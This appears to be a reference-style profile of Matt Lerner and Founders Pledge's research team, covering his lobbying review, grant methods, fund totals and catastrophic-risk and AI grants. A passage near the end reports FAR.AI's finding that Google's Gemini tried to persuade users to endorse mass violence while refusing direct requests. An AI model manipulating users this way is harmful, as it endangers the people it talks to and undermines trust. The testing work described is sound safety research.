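# Matt Lerner: career and work as head of research at Founders Pledge

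## Who is Matt Lerner, and what did he do before Founders Pledge?

Matt Lerner is a quantitative social scientist who leads the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to give. According to his Founders Pledge staff profile, *Matt Lerner*, he took over the team in July 2021 and is now Managing Director, Research. Before that, he worked as a data scientist and a journalist. His posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the name Matt_Lerner are the fullest record of his thinking in those years.

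Members of Founders Pledge, most of them company founders, sign a legally binding promise to give part of their proceeds to charity. In return they get free research and advice, and the organisation handles the administration of their grants. Members can fund any cause, whether or not the researchers recommend it. Lerner has said that the organisation both gets successful entrepreneurs to give at all and tries to steer as much of their giving as it can toward the most effective options. It operates through a non-profit in the United States, a registered charity in Britain and a non-profit company in Germany.

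The idea that some options are much more effective than others comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its standard tool is cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a grant does per dollar. Analysts often measure that good in lives saved or in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) prevented. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

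Lerner gave an example of the reasoning in a forum comment. One programme saves a life for $100,000 and another for $1 million. Both are poor value next to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which he put at about $5,000 per life. If donors give to the more expensive programme for reasons unrelated to results, moving $1 billion of their money to the cheaper one would save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000. Anyone who could bring about that shift for less than $45 million would do at least as well as GiveWell's charities, since saving the 9,000 extra lives at $5,000 each would cost $45 million. Lerner does not want Founders Pledge itself to do this, because he thinks it would pull the organisation away from the best causes, but he thinks the approach deserves somebody's attention.

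He had worked out a general version in an earlier forum note, warning that it was "most likely somehow wrong". He assumed that the DALYs averted per dollar across the charities in a weak cause follow a log-normal distribution, so most charities achieve little and a few achieve far more. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of DALYs averted per dollar, moving a dollar from the median charity to one at the 90th percentile averts an extra e^μ(e^(1.28σ) − 1) DALYs. Lerner's example was a cause in which averting a DALY costs between $100,000 and $100 million, which gives μ = −14.97, σ = 1.76 and a gain of about 0.0000027 DALYs per dollar moved. To match a direct grant that averts a DALY for $100, each dollar spent on persuasion would have to shift roughly $4,000 of other people's money. In his largest project before Founders Pledge, Lerner looked for that kind of leverage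 in politics.

### Training and early jobs

Little of Lerner's career is documented. Founders Pledge lists the World Bank and *The Economist* as his earlier employers and mentions three pieces of past research: large surveys of entrepreneurs in developing countries, a graduate thesis on the effects of direct cash transfers (money that recipients can spend as they choose), and an open-source toolkit that measures the returns to education. The profile doesn't name his university, his degree, the thesis, or the toolkit, and it doesn't date any of this work.

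In a comment on the forum written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, Lerner said he had some limited experience with education research and technology in rich countries. He had come to think that the field had never settled whether it was trying to maximise graduation rates, college entry, test scores, or anything at all. Separately, he asked other users whether a fragmented résumé does harm, and said he had never stayed in a job longer than two and a half years.

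Lerner was an Editorial Fellow at *The Economist* in 2021, a position he compared to being "an old intern". He mentioned it in a forum post on 14 September 2025, *The Economist is hiring a science and technology correspondent*, in which he urged readers with a scientific or technical background to apply. The fellowship was probably in the first half of 2021, because he took over at Founders Pledge that July.

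He argued that the job was valuable because of who reads the paper. He said it has about five million readers a week, largely decision-makers in governments and companies well beyond the English-speaking countries. He thought a correspondent could therefore help set the agenda for elites, a high-leverage position at a time of rapid scientific and technical change. He added that many of the paper's journalists join with no experience of journalism, since editors care more about expertise, clear writing and sound reasoning. Years earlier he had asked on the forum what good journalism achieves and whether anyone could measure it. His 2025 post does not answer the second question or estimate how much good such a correspondent does.

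### The 2020 review of lobbying

On 30 July 2020, Lerner published *Informational Lobbying*, a long review of academic work on whether lobbying changes policy. It took him about 100 hours over several months. He told a commenter that he had looked for such a review, found none, and was motivated to write one because he "wasn't feeling very useful" in his day job.

He started from the Tullock paradox, the puzzle of why companies spend so little on influencing governments that can hand out enormous rewards. The American market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019, while the whole car industry spent $70 million on lobbying, or about 0.01 per cent of that. One explanation is that lobbying hardly works. Another is that it works so well that small sums are enough, in which case charities could use it too.

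Lerner looked only at informational lobbying of the US Congress. This means giving legislators and their staff information in private, such as research, polls, arguments or suggested wording. He left out campaign donations and attempts to stir up the public.

Theories of political influence fall roughly into two kinds, exchange and persuasion. In an exchange, a group gives a legislator money or favours in return for a vote. In persuasion, a lobbyist provides information the legislator lacks. Members of Congress have little time and are unsure what a bill would do or how voters at home would react to it, while the lobbyist has spent money finding out. A poll from a member's own district can change their vote without changing their convictions. The two can also combine, because a donation may buy the meeting where the persuasion happens.

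Lobbyists spend a great deal of effort on legislators who already agree with them, which the persuasion theories do not easily explain. Austen-Smith and Wright explained this as counteractive lobbying, in which a group visits its friends to stop the other side from winning them over. Hall and Deardorff proposed instead that lobbyists supply free labour. An allied legislator has too few staff to pursue all of their goals, so the lobbyist contributes research, contacts and sometimes draft text for a bill. Lerner thought both explanations could be true. He also drew on a model by Denzau and Munger in which groups gain influence most easily where voters are uninformed or indifferent, since a legislator then risks little by going along.

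The evidence for this is weaker than Lerner would have liked. To his knowledge, nobody has run a controlled experiment on informational lobbying, and simple comparisons mislead because groups may lobby hardest when they already expect to win. The better studies use an instrument, which is something that changes how much a group lobbies but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. In a study of American cities, Goldstein and You used the existence of a direct flight to Washington as their instrument. They found that a 10 per cent rise in a city's lobbying went with 10 per cent more in earmarks (sums that Congress reserves for a named purpose) and 4 per cent more in federal stimulus grants. The average city spent about $20,000 on lobbying and received about $1 million in earmarks and $130 million in grants, so an extra dollar of lobbying would have returned $50 in earmarks and $2,600 in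 grants. Lerner found the study convincing on the whole, but he noted that a direct flight might also lead legislators to send a city money by making them more familiar with it.

Other results were more modest. De Figueiredo and Silverman found that universities gained about $5 in earmarks per extra dollar of lobbying, but only if they had a representative on a congressional appropriations committee. Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of issues for several years, interviewed the people involved, and found that defenders of the status quo usually won. Burstein and Linton had earlier reviewed 53 articles containing 230 estimated effects of political organisations on policy. About half were statistically significant, and about a fifth were large enough to matter.

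Lerner's answer to whether lobbying works was "a very heavily qualified yes". He was 85 per cent confident that informational lobbying can shift policy, 70 per cent confident that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for one, and 60 per cent confident that the balance of lobbying between the two sides affects the result. He had found almost no published studies with null results, which suggested to him that some researchers had not published theirs, so he advised against taking any figure for the size of the effect from the literature. Animal Ask, an animal advocacy research group, later cited his review to support the finding that lobbying is "often successful in general", which is a stronger claim than Lerner's. He told one commenter that any given attempt to change policy is extraordinarily unlikely to succeed, and that the case for trying rests on small increases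 in the odds of very valuable policies.

This led Lerner to propose what he called "effective lobbying". He wanted funders to pick many policies with large expected benefits and little organised opposition, and to spend a modest amount on each, whereas an ordinary lobbyist takes the client's issue as given. His examples included an emergency fund for disease outbreaks, taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and national adoption of the Asilomar principles for AI safety.

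He then tried to estimate what the good would cost, with a simulation that drew thousands of random combinations from ranges he had chosen himself:

| Input | Range (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| Cost of lobbying for one policy | $20,000 to $10 million |
| Change in the chance that the policy passes | 0 to 5 percentage points |
| Value of the policy if it passes | 1 to 100 million DALYs |

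He added a 10 per cent chance that the lobbyists would back a harmful policy by mistake. The median result was $879 per DALY, with a one-in-five chance of a figure between $0 and $50. The 95 per cent interval ran from −$157,632 to almost $28 million. A negative figure means that the money spent does harm.

The median is an odd summary for such a model because effective altruists usually judge a gamble by its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. With a log-normal range this wide, that average lies far out in the tail. The median policy in Lerner's simulation is worth 10,000 DALYs, but the average is roughly 600 million, more than the top of the range he gave. Nearly all the expected benefit therefore comes from a few enormous successes, and the studies of tariffs and earmarks provide little evidence about those. Lerner later said he based his figure for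 the chance of success only on a rough sense of the literature.

The commenters mostly criticized the model and the proposal, not the main claim. Stephen Clare, then at Founders Pledge, doubted that the chance of success clusters around 2.5 points. He suspected that some policies are close to hopeless while others would pass with the right push. A colleague of Clare's who posts as jackva pointed out that the model averaged over every context and treated spending and success as unrelated, even though Lerner had emphasized in the review that success depends on context and strategy. Jackva thought Lerner needed separate models for situations such as pushing a new idea or defending an old policy from repeal, and that a bad general model could be worse than none because readers trust numbers too much.

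Lerner conceded most of this, but defended the exercise as a way of seeing what lobbying would have to achieve to be worth the money. The two also disagreed about how the uncertainty would change if higher spending went with a higher chance of success. Jackva expected it to shrink, while Lerner expected it to grow because the product of two correlated quantities varies more. Jackva had the stronger case, because cost per DALY has spending in the numerator and the chance of success in the denominator, and a ratio varies less when both rise together.

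Lerner withdrew two of the review's original conclusions during the forum thread. He had put 80 per cent confidence on the claim that well-resourced groups are no likelier to succeed than poorer ones. Jamie Harris, another forum user, pointed out that Baumgartner and colleagues explained the weak link between money and success differently: the status quo already reflects earlier victories by the rich, so they have little left to win. Lerner struck the claim and said his confidence in it had fallen below 50 per cent. He also withdrew the claim, originally held at 65 per cent confidence, that lobbying works better on issues the public does not care about.

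Harris also had an objection that bears directly on "effective lobbying". In the same book, Baumgartner and colleagues reported 17 issues on which only one side had mobilised, and found that a lack of opposition was a good predictor of failure. Often nobody had resisted because the proposal had little chance of passing. Lerner replied that opponents may wait until a proposal becomes a threat, and that he had meant weak opposition as well as none. His account of how opponents behave is fair, but it makes the quiet issues he hoped to find harder to recognise in advance. The claim about public attention was also gone, so his method for choosing policies had lost much of its support.

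A user named lukeprog suggested looking at federal agencies, which have less power than Congress but are often easier to influence. Lerner had come to suspect the same by the end of his reading. But he worried that the next administration could undo an agency's rule as easily as a lobbyist had obtained it, whereas a law becomes part of the status quo and is hard to change. Ben West, who had worked on healthcare policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, replied that, in his experience, agencies also have a good deal of inertia, and uncontroversial corrections to badly drafted rules tend to last.

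On 11 August 2020, jackva invited Lerner to present the review to Founders Pledge's journal club, where staff discuss research relevant to their work. Lerner accepted, but warned that he was still revising the text in response to criticism from jackva, Clare and others.

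## How did he come to lead the research team, and what does the job involve?

Lerner was appointed in July 2021, eleven months after jackva invited him to the journal club. The 2020 forum thread is the only public record of contact between him and Founders Pledge before then, and any link between it and the job is a guess. There is no public account of how Founders Pledge recruited him, whom he succeeded, or whether he held an earlier post there.

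His title for the first few years was Research Director, according to the American tax filings for 2022, 2023 and 2024 collected in ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*. His absence from the 2021 filing proves little, because the form covers only officers and the best-paid employees, and he had worked there for half the year at most. Founders Pledge's *Our story*, which includes a staff list and figures from January 2025, lists him as Managing Director, Research, and a member of the senior team. His forum profile kept the older title, and nothing indicates that his work changed when his title did.

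The team he runs had 14 people according to *Our unique ingredients*, part of Founders Pledge's ten-year report, and 16 according to an undated Founders Pledge job advertisement. The team studies problems such as malaria, climate change and nuclear war, and looks for organisations that Founders Pledge members should fund.

### From an idea to a recommendation

Founders Pledge's undated guide *How we think about charity evaluation* describes the research method. Researchers begin with rough guesses about how important a problem is, whether anyone can do much about it, and whether philanthropic money would make a difference. They then review the literature, which can take from two days to two months, and interview experts to try to work out why the experts believe what they do. If the cause still looks promising, they search for organisations already carrying out the best solutions. Researchers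 also get some time for topics of their own choosing.

Where there is enough data, the team estimates cost-effectiveness. It calculates what the next dollar would achieve, which can differ a lot from what the average dollar has achieved, and then discounts the result for uncertainty. If a charity seems to save two lives per $1,000 but the team has only 50 per cent confidence in the analysis, it counts the charity as saving one life per $1,000.

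The expected value of a grant for policy work depends on its chance of success. A grant with a 1 per cent chance is worth a thousand times more than one with a 0.001 per cent chance, all else equal, but few people can tell such probabilities apart by instinct. The researchers therefore record forecasts about every charity they recommend, such as how much money it will raise next year, and score them afterwards. In a forum comment, Lerner told the maker of a forecasting tool that he had already installed it at Founders Pledge, where the team had been keeping its forecasts in a Google spreadsheet. He asked for Brier scores, which measure how far a person's probabilities were from what happened, and calibration curves, which show whether events given a 70 per cent chance occur about 70 per cent of the time.

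For subjects such as conflict between great powers, the team has few usable numbers, so one researcher builds a case for the grant, as a lawyer might, and colleagues and outside reviewers look for flaws in it. Founders Pledge's claim that it recommends only grants with "watertight" cases is too strong, because a grant for unofficial diplomacy succeeds only if a long series of uncertain steps all go right.

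The guide uses a thought experiment about 1,000 charities to support the premise that charities differ greatly. Each saves between 1 and 100 lives and costs between $1,000 and $100,000, with every value equally likely and no link between cost and lives saved. According to the guide, the top 0.1 per cent are about 100 times as good as the average, which is impossible on those assumptions. The average is about 2.3 lives per $1,000, so even a charity that saved 100 lives for $1,000 would be only about 43 times as good. The cut-off for the top 0.1 per cent is about 27 times the average. Choosing carefully still makes a large difference in this example, but a much smaller one than Founders Pledge tells its donors.

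An organisation that passes becomes a "high-impact funding opportunity", the term used in Founders Pledge's *Our methodology*. The team had identified 179 such charities and projects by the time of the ten-year report. Community managers and advisers take the recommendations to members.

### Who decides where the money goes

With an advised grant, the researcher writes up the opportunity and defends it, but the donor decides. In its job advertisement *Global Health & Development Researcher and Grantmaker*, Founders Pledge expected the successful candidate to make multimillion-dollar recommendations every month and to answer very wealthy donors' detailed questions as "the expert in the room". According to Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*, 136 members received tailored advice that year and followed 60 per cent of the recommendations, which sent more than $21 million to the team's choices.

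Members can pay a charity directly or use a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds and from which the donor recommends grants over time. According to Founders Pledge's *Giving infrastructure*, a member puts in cash, shares or cryptocurrency, reads the research or talks to an adviser, and then asks Founders Pledge to make a grant. American members get tax relief as soon as they put the money in, and can invest it while they decide where to give it. They choose the recipient, although Founders Pledge applies a "Zero Harm" policy to grants from these accounts.

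Money can therefore reach Founders Pledge long before it reaches a working charity. The American non-profit received $142.8 million in contributions in 2024, and its net assets rose from $6.7 million to $116.2 million over the year. Those assets cover everything it holds, including money for its managed funds.

Donors to a managed fund let staff decide where their money goes. Founders Pledge opened its Climate Change Fund and its Global Health and Development Fund in 2020, according to the EA Forum. The Patient Philanthropy Fund followed in 2021 and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2022. The Patient Philanthropy Fund plans to invest donations for decades or centuries until an exceptional opportunity appears. Founders Pledge also has an Animal Welfare Fund.

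Most fund managers are researchers on Lerner's team. In *Cause Area Lead* (2025), a job advertisement for someone to lead its work on catastrophic risks, Founders Pledge offered a share in decisions about the related fund's grants and asked the new lead to coordinate with Lerner on wider goals. So fund managers appear to choose individual grants while Lerner oversees the research as a whole. It is not public whether he approves each grant or can block one.

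Lerner wants more of the money to go through the funds. He wrote in July 2025 that this would bring "greater flexibility, greater efficiency, and indeed greater impact", without going into detail. His colleagues have made the case more fully. In Founders Pledge's *How we work with the world's most effective climate charities*, the climate team points out that even when a grant is excellent, the next $100 million to the same organisation may not be as good, so a standing list of recommended charities soon goes out of date. *Running the Global Health & Development Fund* explains that the health fund's managers wanted to back work that other funders neglect partly because no single donor can easily claim the credit for it.

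The Climate Fund can also act quickly. In March 2025 Breakthrough Energy, a major backer of American energy innovation policy, suddenly closed its policy programme. The next month, the fund granted $3.5 million so that former staff could continue the work in a new organisation. Finding and persuading individual donors would probably have taken longer.

The drawback of a fund is that it removes an outside check. For an advised grant, the researchers have to convince somebody outside their team, whereas fund managers can both do the research and award the money. The funds have also relied on a few very large gifts. One donor gave $40 million for climate work in 2024. By the time of the ten-year report, donors had contributed $72.6 million to the funds, which had paid out $41.3 million.

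### Three misconceptions, and the money

On 9 July 2025 Lerner posted *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* on the forum, an article by Hannah Yang, who leads communications for the research team. In the introduction, Lerner listed three misconceptions he often encountered: that Founders Pledge works only on climate, that its members' interests drive its choices, and that it moves little money.

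The article supports him on climate. Yang's ten grants total about $44 million, of which $24.4 million went to education, poverty and anti-corruption work, $12.5 million to climate and $7.4 million to catastrophic risks. However, they were a selection from the largest grants, and climate funding has grown since. In December 2025 Founders Pledge directed $23 million to DEPLOY/US, which builds support for climate action among American conservatives. This was its largest high-impact grant ever, nearly twice the size of Yang's three climate grants combined.

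Lerner's denial about members' interests needs further qualification, some of which comes from his own earlier forum comment. He explained there that Founders Pledge had historically sorted its recommendations into three "worldviews": people alive today, the long-term future, and animals. Advisers can much more easily persuade a member who cares about rare diseases to fund malaria work than to care about chickens. The team therefore compared causes within each worldview and avoided comparing the worldviews with one another. It had no researcher dedicated to animal welfare, partly because members gave less to that cause, though Lerner admitted that they might have given less because there was no researcher. So members' interests influence which questions the team studies, even if they don't determine the answers. Members also paid more than 30 per cent of the organisation's running costs in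 2024, according to a later version of Founders Pledge's *Our story*.

How much money Founders Pledge moves depends on what one counts. These figures come from the 2022 report, Yang's article and Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026):

| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $26 million | Grants to the team's recommendations | 2022 |
| $66 million | Grants to the team's recommendations | 2015 to 2022 |
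| Over $323 million | Money moved to organisations the team identified as high-impact | Ten years to 2025 |
| About $493 million | Grants by members and the public to the team's recommendations | All years to March 2026 |
| $196 million | Money for the team's recommendations | Probably 2025 |
| Almost $298 million | Members' grants to charities of any kind | 2025 |
| Over $1.7 billion | All giving by members | All years to March 2026 |

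Founders Pledge gives no period for the $196 million, but prints it directly below other results for 2025. It also reports that every dollar donated to Founders Pledge that year helped to move $31.10 to charity, of which $16.90, or 54 per cent, went to the team's recommendations. But $196 million is 66 per cent of $298 million, so the two totals can't cover the same money. The most likely explanation is that only the $196 million includes gifts from the public.

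The all-time total is also uncertain. *Change and Continuity* (Goldberg, 2026) puts the community's giving at more than $2 billion, but the impact summary puts it at $1.7 billion. Goldberg may have counted more people, or money still held in accounts. The 2022 report distinguished the $839 million the community had donated to "the charitable sector" from the $284 million granted to charities and funds.

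If the totals for recommended organisations are comparable, more than four-fifths of that money has moved since the end of 2022, while Lerner has led research. It is impossible to say how much of the growth is due to him. Membership grew from 1,767 at the end of 2022 to more than 2,300, and some individual gifts were very large. An emergency fund also mobilised over $13 million in six months after the United States suspended foreign aid in early 2025. None of the totals shows what members would have given without the advice, though the team tries to make that kind of counterfactual comparison when it judges a charity.

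In the same post, Lerner announced a plan to roughly triple giving to highly cost-effective opportunities over five years, but he gave no starting figure. That giving averaged about $100 million a year between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2025, again assuming the totals are comparable, so tripling it would mean about $300 million a year. If the $196 million is for 2025, Founders Pledge had already reached almost two-thirds of that amount.

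The health results for 2025 are projections that the year's Founders Pledge grants will protect 29.8 million children from parasitic worms and enrol 736,000 infants in vaccination programmes. Founders Pledge has followed at least one older grant through to delivery. In March 2021, before Lerner arrived, the Global Health and Development Fund gave $11,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which bought 7,747 mosquito nets. Families in Guinea received them in June 2022, and checks on the nets followed that winter. Founders Pledge expected the nets to prevent ten deaths, at about $1,100 each. That is less than a quarter of the $5,000 per life that Lerner has quoted for GiveWell's top charities, perhaps because it covers only the nets, not their distribution.

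### The organisation around him

David Goldberg, who started Founders Pledge in 2015, was chief executive for most of Lerner's time there. In early 2026 he announced that Charlotte Monico, the chief operating officer, would succeed him. Monico joined as a member in 2018 and had worked with Goldberg since 2019. Founders Pledge now lists Goldberg as Founder and President, and Monico signed the closing message of the 2025 impact report as chief executive (Monico 2026, *Looking Ahead*). Goldberg wrote that "not much will change" for research, and Lerner has kept his title.

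Research leads under Lerner run the work on the main causes. Noah Fishman, a former supply chain and data consultant, is Research Operations Lead, according to Founders Pledge's *Noah Fishman*. Founders Pledge advertised that job as reporting directly to Lerner and covering standard workflows, peer review, a searchable archive of past research, and the automation of routine tasks. The team needs such systems because it recommends millions of dollars in grants each month, and the advertisement suggests that some of them were still missing.

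Lerner also speaks at events for members. In 2022 he held an online conversation with the author Sam Harris, part of a programme of 15 events that drew 173 members.

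## What has his team done on catastrophic risks and AI, and with whom?

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster. Founders Pledge opened its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2022 to pay for work against them. It hoped to attract both donors who worry about the distant future and donors who don't. *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) gives the example of protective equipment, which would help against both a natural pandemic and a germ designed as a weapon.

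The Fund focuses on relations between the United States, China and Russia. A war between them would be a catastrophe in itself, and Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* treats cooperation between great powers as a precondition for coping with very powerful AI.

The Fund was small until recently. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, donors had given it $10.9 million by the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in that year. It had granted $3.6 million, including $1.7 million in 2025. Its grants up to the end of 2024 therefore totaled about $1.9 million, less than the team arranged for some single projects with money from individual donors.

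### Who runs the programme

Lerner now leads the catastrophic risks programme as well as running the research team. Founders Pledge lists two people with him: Sammy Martin, a researcher who joined in 2025, and Eli Sepulveda, a research assistant since October 2024. Other people were in charge for most of the Fund's existence.

Christian Ruhl, the Fund's first manager, joined Founders Pledge in November 2021, four months after Lerner took over research, according to its page *Christian Ruhl*. He started as a researcher, did the team's work on nuclear escalation, and became Global Catastrophic Risks Lead. He moved to Coefficient Giving, another philanthropic funder, in June 2025, according to that organisation's page *Christian Ruhl*. Founders Pledge still describes him as co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026, so he may have kept some role after he left.

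The next lead was Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former American diplomat, whose appointment Founders Pledge announced in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, a summary of 2025 that probably dates from spring 2026, still names her as lead. Lerner therefore seems to have taken over later in 2026, perhaps only as interim lead.

Martin works on AI safety and international security. Tom Barnes, who joined as a researcher in September 2021, wrote the team's main guide to AI. He published it in June 2024 and announced it to forum readers in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024). In *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, he recommended FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Institute for Law and AI. Barnes is no longer on the programme's staff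 list, but two of the four organisations he recommended received grants in 2026.

Lerner was head of research throughout this work, but his colleagues did most of the research behind the grants below. How much he shaped their conclusions is not public.

### Three large grants

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, began with $1.86 million from Founders Pledge in 2022. Yang explains that the lab was meant to study how the rapid military adoption of AI and other new technologies affects international security, and what governments can do about it. It has since published work on gaps in the governance of advanced AI models. In early 2024, according to Founders Pledge, it presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI labs evade American export controls on advanced chips. Governments can use this evidence, but it concerns trade enforcement more than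 the untested military algorithms that Yang emphasises.

The largest sum in this group went to work on biological risks, and the second-largest to work on nuclear escalation. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, approached Founders Pledge with a plan for an independent body to strengthen biosecurity standards around the world. A $3 million grant launched it as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Yang justified the grant by arguing that almost no country has effective national oversight of potentially dangerous biological research.

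IBBIS first focused on DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the DNA needed to make a dangerous virus. To screen orders, companies check for dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for them. IBBIS has launched the Common Mechanism, an open-source screening tool. How much it improves safety depends on how many companies use it, because a customer rejected by one company can try a less careful one.

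The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, received $2.5 million for "Averting Armageddon", a three-year project on limiting nuclear escalation. Yang dates the commitment to 2023, while Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the grant under January 2024. The idea came from the team's nuclear research. Most funders try to prevent nuclear war, and few support work on what happens if prevention fails. But a full exchange could kill billions more people than a few explosions, so even slightly better odds of stopping early would be very valuable. The field was also short of money after the MacArthur Foundation, once a major funder, withdrew. Yang describes the project's aims but reports no results.

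Founders Pledge lists the IBBIS and Carnegie grants as advised grants, so outside donors paid for them. The $1.86 million for Berkeley probably came from outside donors too, since it would otherwise make up nearly all of the Fund's giving before 2025.

In May 2025 the Fund granted $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, drawing on Ruhl's research. The American Enterprise Institute also joined the project. That year Founders Pledge also set up a consortium of nuclear funders with partners including Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens. In its first round, the consortium received nearly 500 applications and funded 12 of them, for a total of $5.44 million.

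### AI grants since 2024

Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc*, a profile compiled from the American non-profit's tax filings, lists the ten largest recipients of the non-profit's grants in 2024. Several of them work on AI. RAND, a large policy research institute, received $1.0 million. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received $726,000, and MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, received $584,000. Two organisations with "artificial intelligence" in their names received $1.1 million and $540,000.

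These payments don't prove that Lerner's team recommended any of the five. ProPublica confirms that the non-profit operated a donor-advised fund that year, so members may have chosen some of the recipients themselves. The payments total almost $4 million, about twice what the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund had granted in total by then, so at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere, most likely from members' accounts. RAND also works on many other subjects, so its payment may not have been for AI.

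The Fund's own grants are easier to trace. In 2025 about $990,000 of its $1.68 million went to seven projects mainly about AI. For 2026, Martin described five more in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026):

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
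| 2025 | INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and on AI in biology |
| 2025 | Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A US government placement in AI and biosecurity |
| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on AI that could match or surpass humans |
| 2025 | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |
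| 2025 | Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and a year's salary for one journalist |
| 2025 | Brookings and Hoover institutions | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on the results of US-China talks |
| 2026 | FAR.AI | $500,000 | Testing whether AI models manipulate people |
| 2026 | Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination between AI policy and biosecurity groups |
| 2026 | Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the European Union |
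| 2026 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity in defence of British AI safety policy |
| 2026 | EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of AI test results |

Much of the 2025 funding went to unofficial diplomacy, in which retired officials and other experts talk when their governments can't or won't. The countries can be chosen deliberately. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, for example, control much of the equipment and manufacturing behind advanced AI chips, so limits on AI would be hard to enforce without them. Yet they had no regular forum for discussing AI's risks with the United States.

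Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. The Fund's six diplomatic grants in 2025, including two on nuclear matters, came to about $930,000, so the Fund is one of the largest funders in a tiny field. The lack of other funding may leave unusually good opportunities open, but it may also reflect other funders' doubts that the talks work. Public evidence can't settle this, because there is almost no record of the crises that talks prevent.

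In 2026 the emphasis moved to testing AI systems. On 2 August the European Union's AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models, but Martin argued that it lacked the means to test them for manipulation. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for such material. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That is better evidence than most of these grants have, but it concerns FAR.AI's earlier work, and work under the new grant has yet to produce comparable results.

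Apart Research was to supply measurements for the same office. Founders Pledge dates both grants to June, at most two months before the new powers began. The EvalEval grant addresses the problem that the same model can get different scores on the same test because researchers don't record the testing conditions. The coalition has written a common format for results, which the US government's AI testing centre has adopted.

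Martin's other two grants are more political. He made one because he feared that a British government could quickly dismantle Britain's AI Security Institute, which took years to build, and he thought defending it would cost much less than rebuilding it. The other went to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations. That grant followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, when dozens of groups duplicated one another's work and sent the public contradictory messages.

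The five grants total $1.16 million. Members gave $200,000 of that directly, so the Fund gave about $965,000, slightly less than the "over $1M" Martin credits it with.

### Lerner's view of forecasting

In a 2026 forum comment, Lerner said he had investigated Founders Pledge's latest large forecasting grant, which started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. He didn't name the think tank, but it was probably the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a grant launched a programme there to forecast strategic risks and bring forecasting methods into NATO governments.

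He was responding to Marcus Abramovitch's *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026). Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He did not object to risky grants, but thought funders should stop making them if the big successes never came. Malaria charities could point to lives saved and animal charities to hens out of cages, but he saw very little sign that forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions. He suspected that funders kept paying for forecasting because it is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

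Lerner agreed with much of this. He thought forecasting had more prestige among effective altruists than its promise or the evidence justified, and that its supporters needed more discipline. But he wasn't sure they had spent too much, and he thought it was far too early to know whether the work had been useful. He noted that he was a "superforecaster", that Founders Pledge had made many forecasting grants, and that he was giving his personal views.

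His main complaint was that Abramovitch had lumped together four kinds of work: making forecasts more accurate, spreading forecasting through new platforms, building it into influential institutions, and supporting groups whose forecasts other people use. He saw little value in spending more to make forecasts slightly more accurate, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65 per cent forecast than on a 63 per cent one. Financial firms might, he thought, but in that case good forecasters should be earning much more than they do.

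The arithmetic of Brier scores supports him. If an event's true probability is 65 per cent, a forecaster who says 63 worsens their score by an average of only 0.02², or 0.0004. It would take roughly 9,000 such questions to distinguish them from a forecaster who says 65 by two standard errors. But the example suits his argument because it comes from the middle of the scale. The probabilities of catastrophic risks are often small, and a change from 1 per cent to 3 per cent triples the expected harm. An institution might well act differently on that, if anyone could make such forecasts reliably.

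Lerner's case for building forecasting into institutions depends less on the numbers. Almost everyone he interviewed about the think tank grant saw good forecasts as nearly a by-product of the process. To make a forecast, staff have to ask a precise question, break their reasoning into parts and find out where they disagree, and they get an estimate they can revise as events unfold. Lerner compared a Brier score to a company's performance target, since both stand in for the real goal, which in forecasting is good judgement.

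This is plausible, but it makes a forecasting grant harder to assess. If the process is what matters, accurate predictions won't show that the grant worked. Someone has to find out whether decisions improved, which is the evidence Abramovitch was asking for. Lerner also said that institutions either welcome these methods or think in a way that clearly shows they need them. On that reasoning, an institution's lack of interest supports the grant as much as its enthusiasm does.

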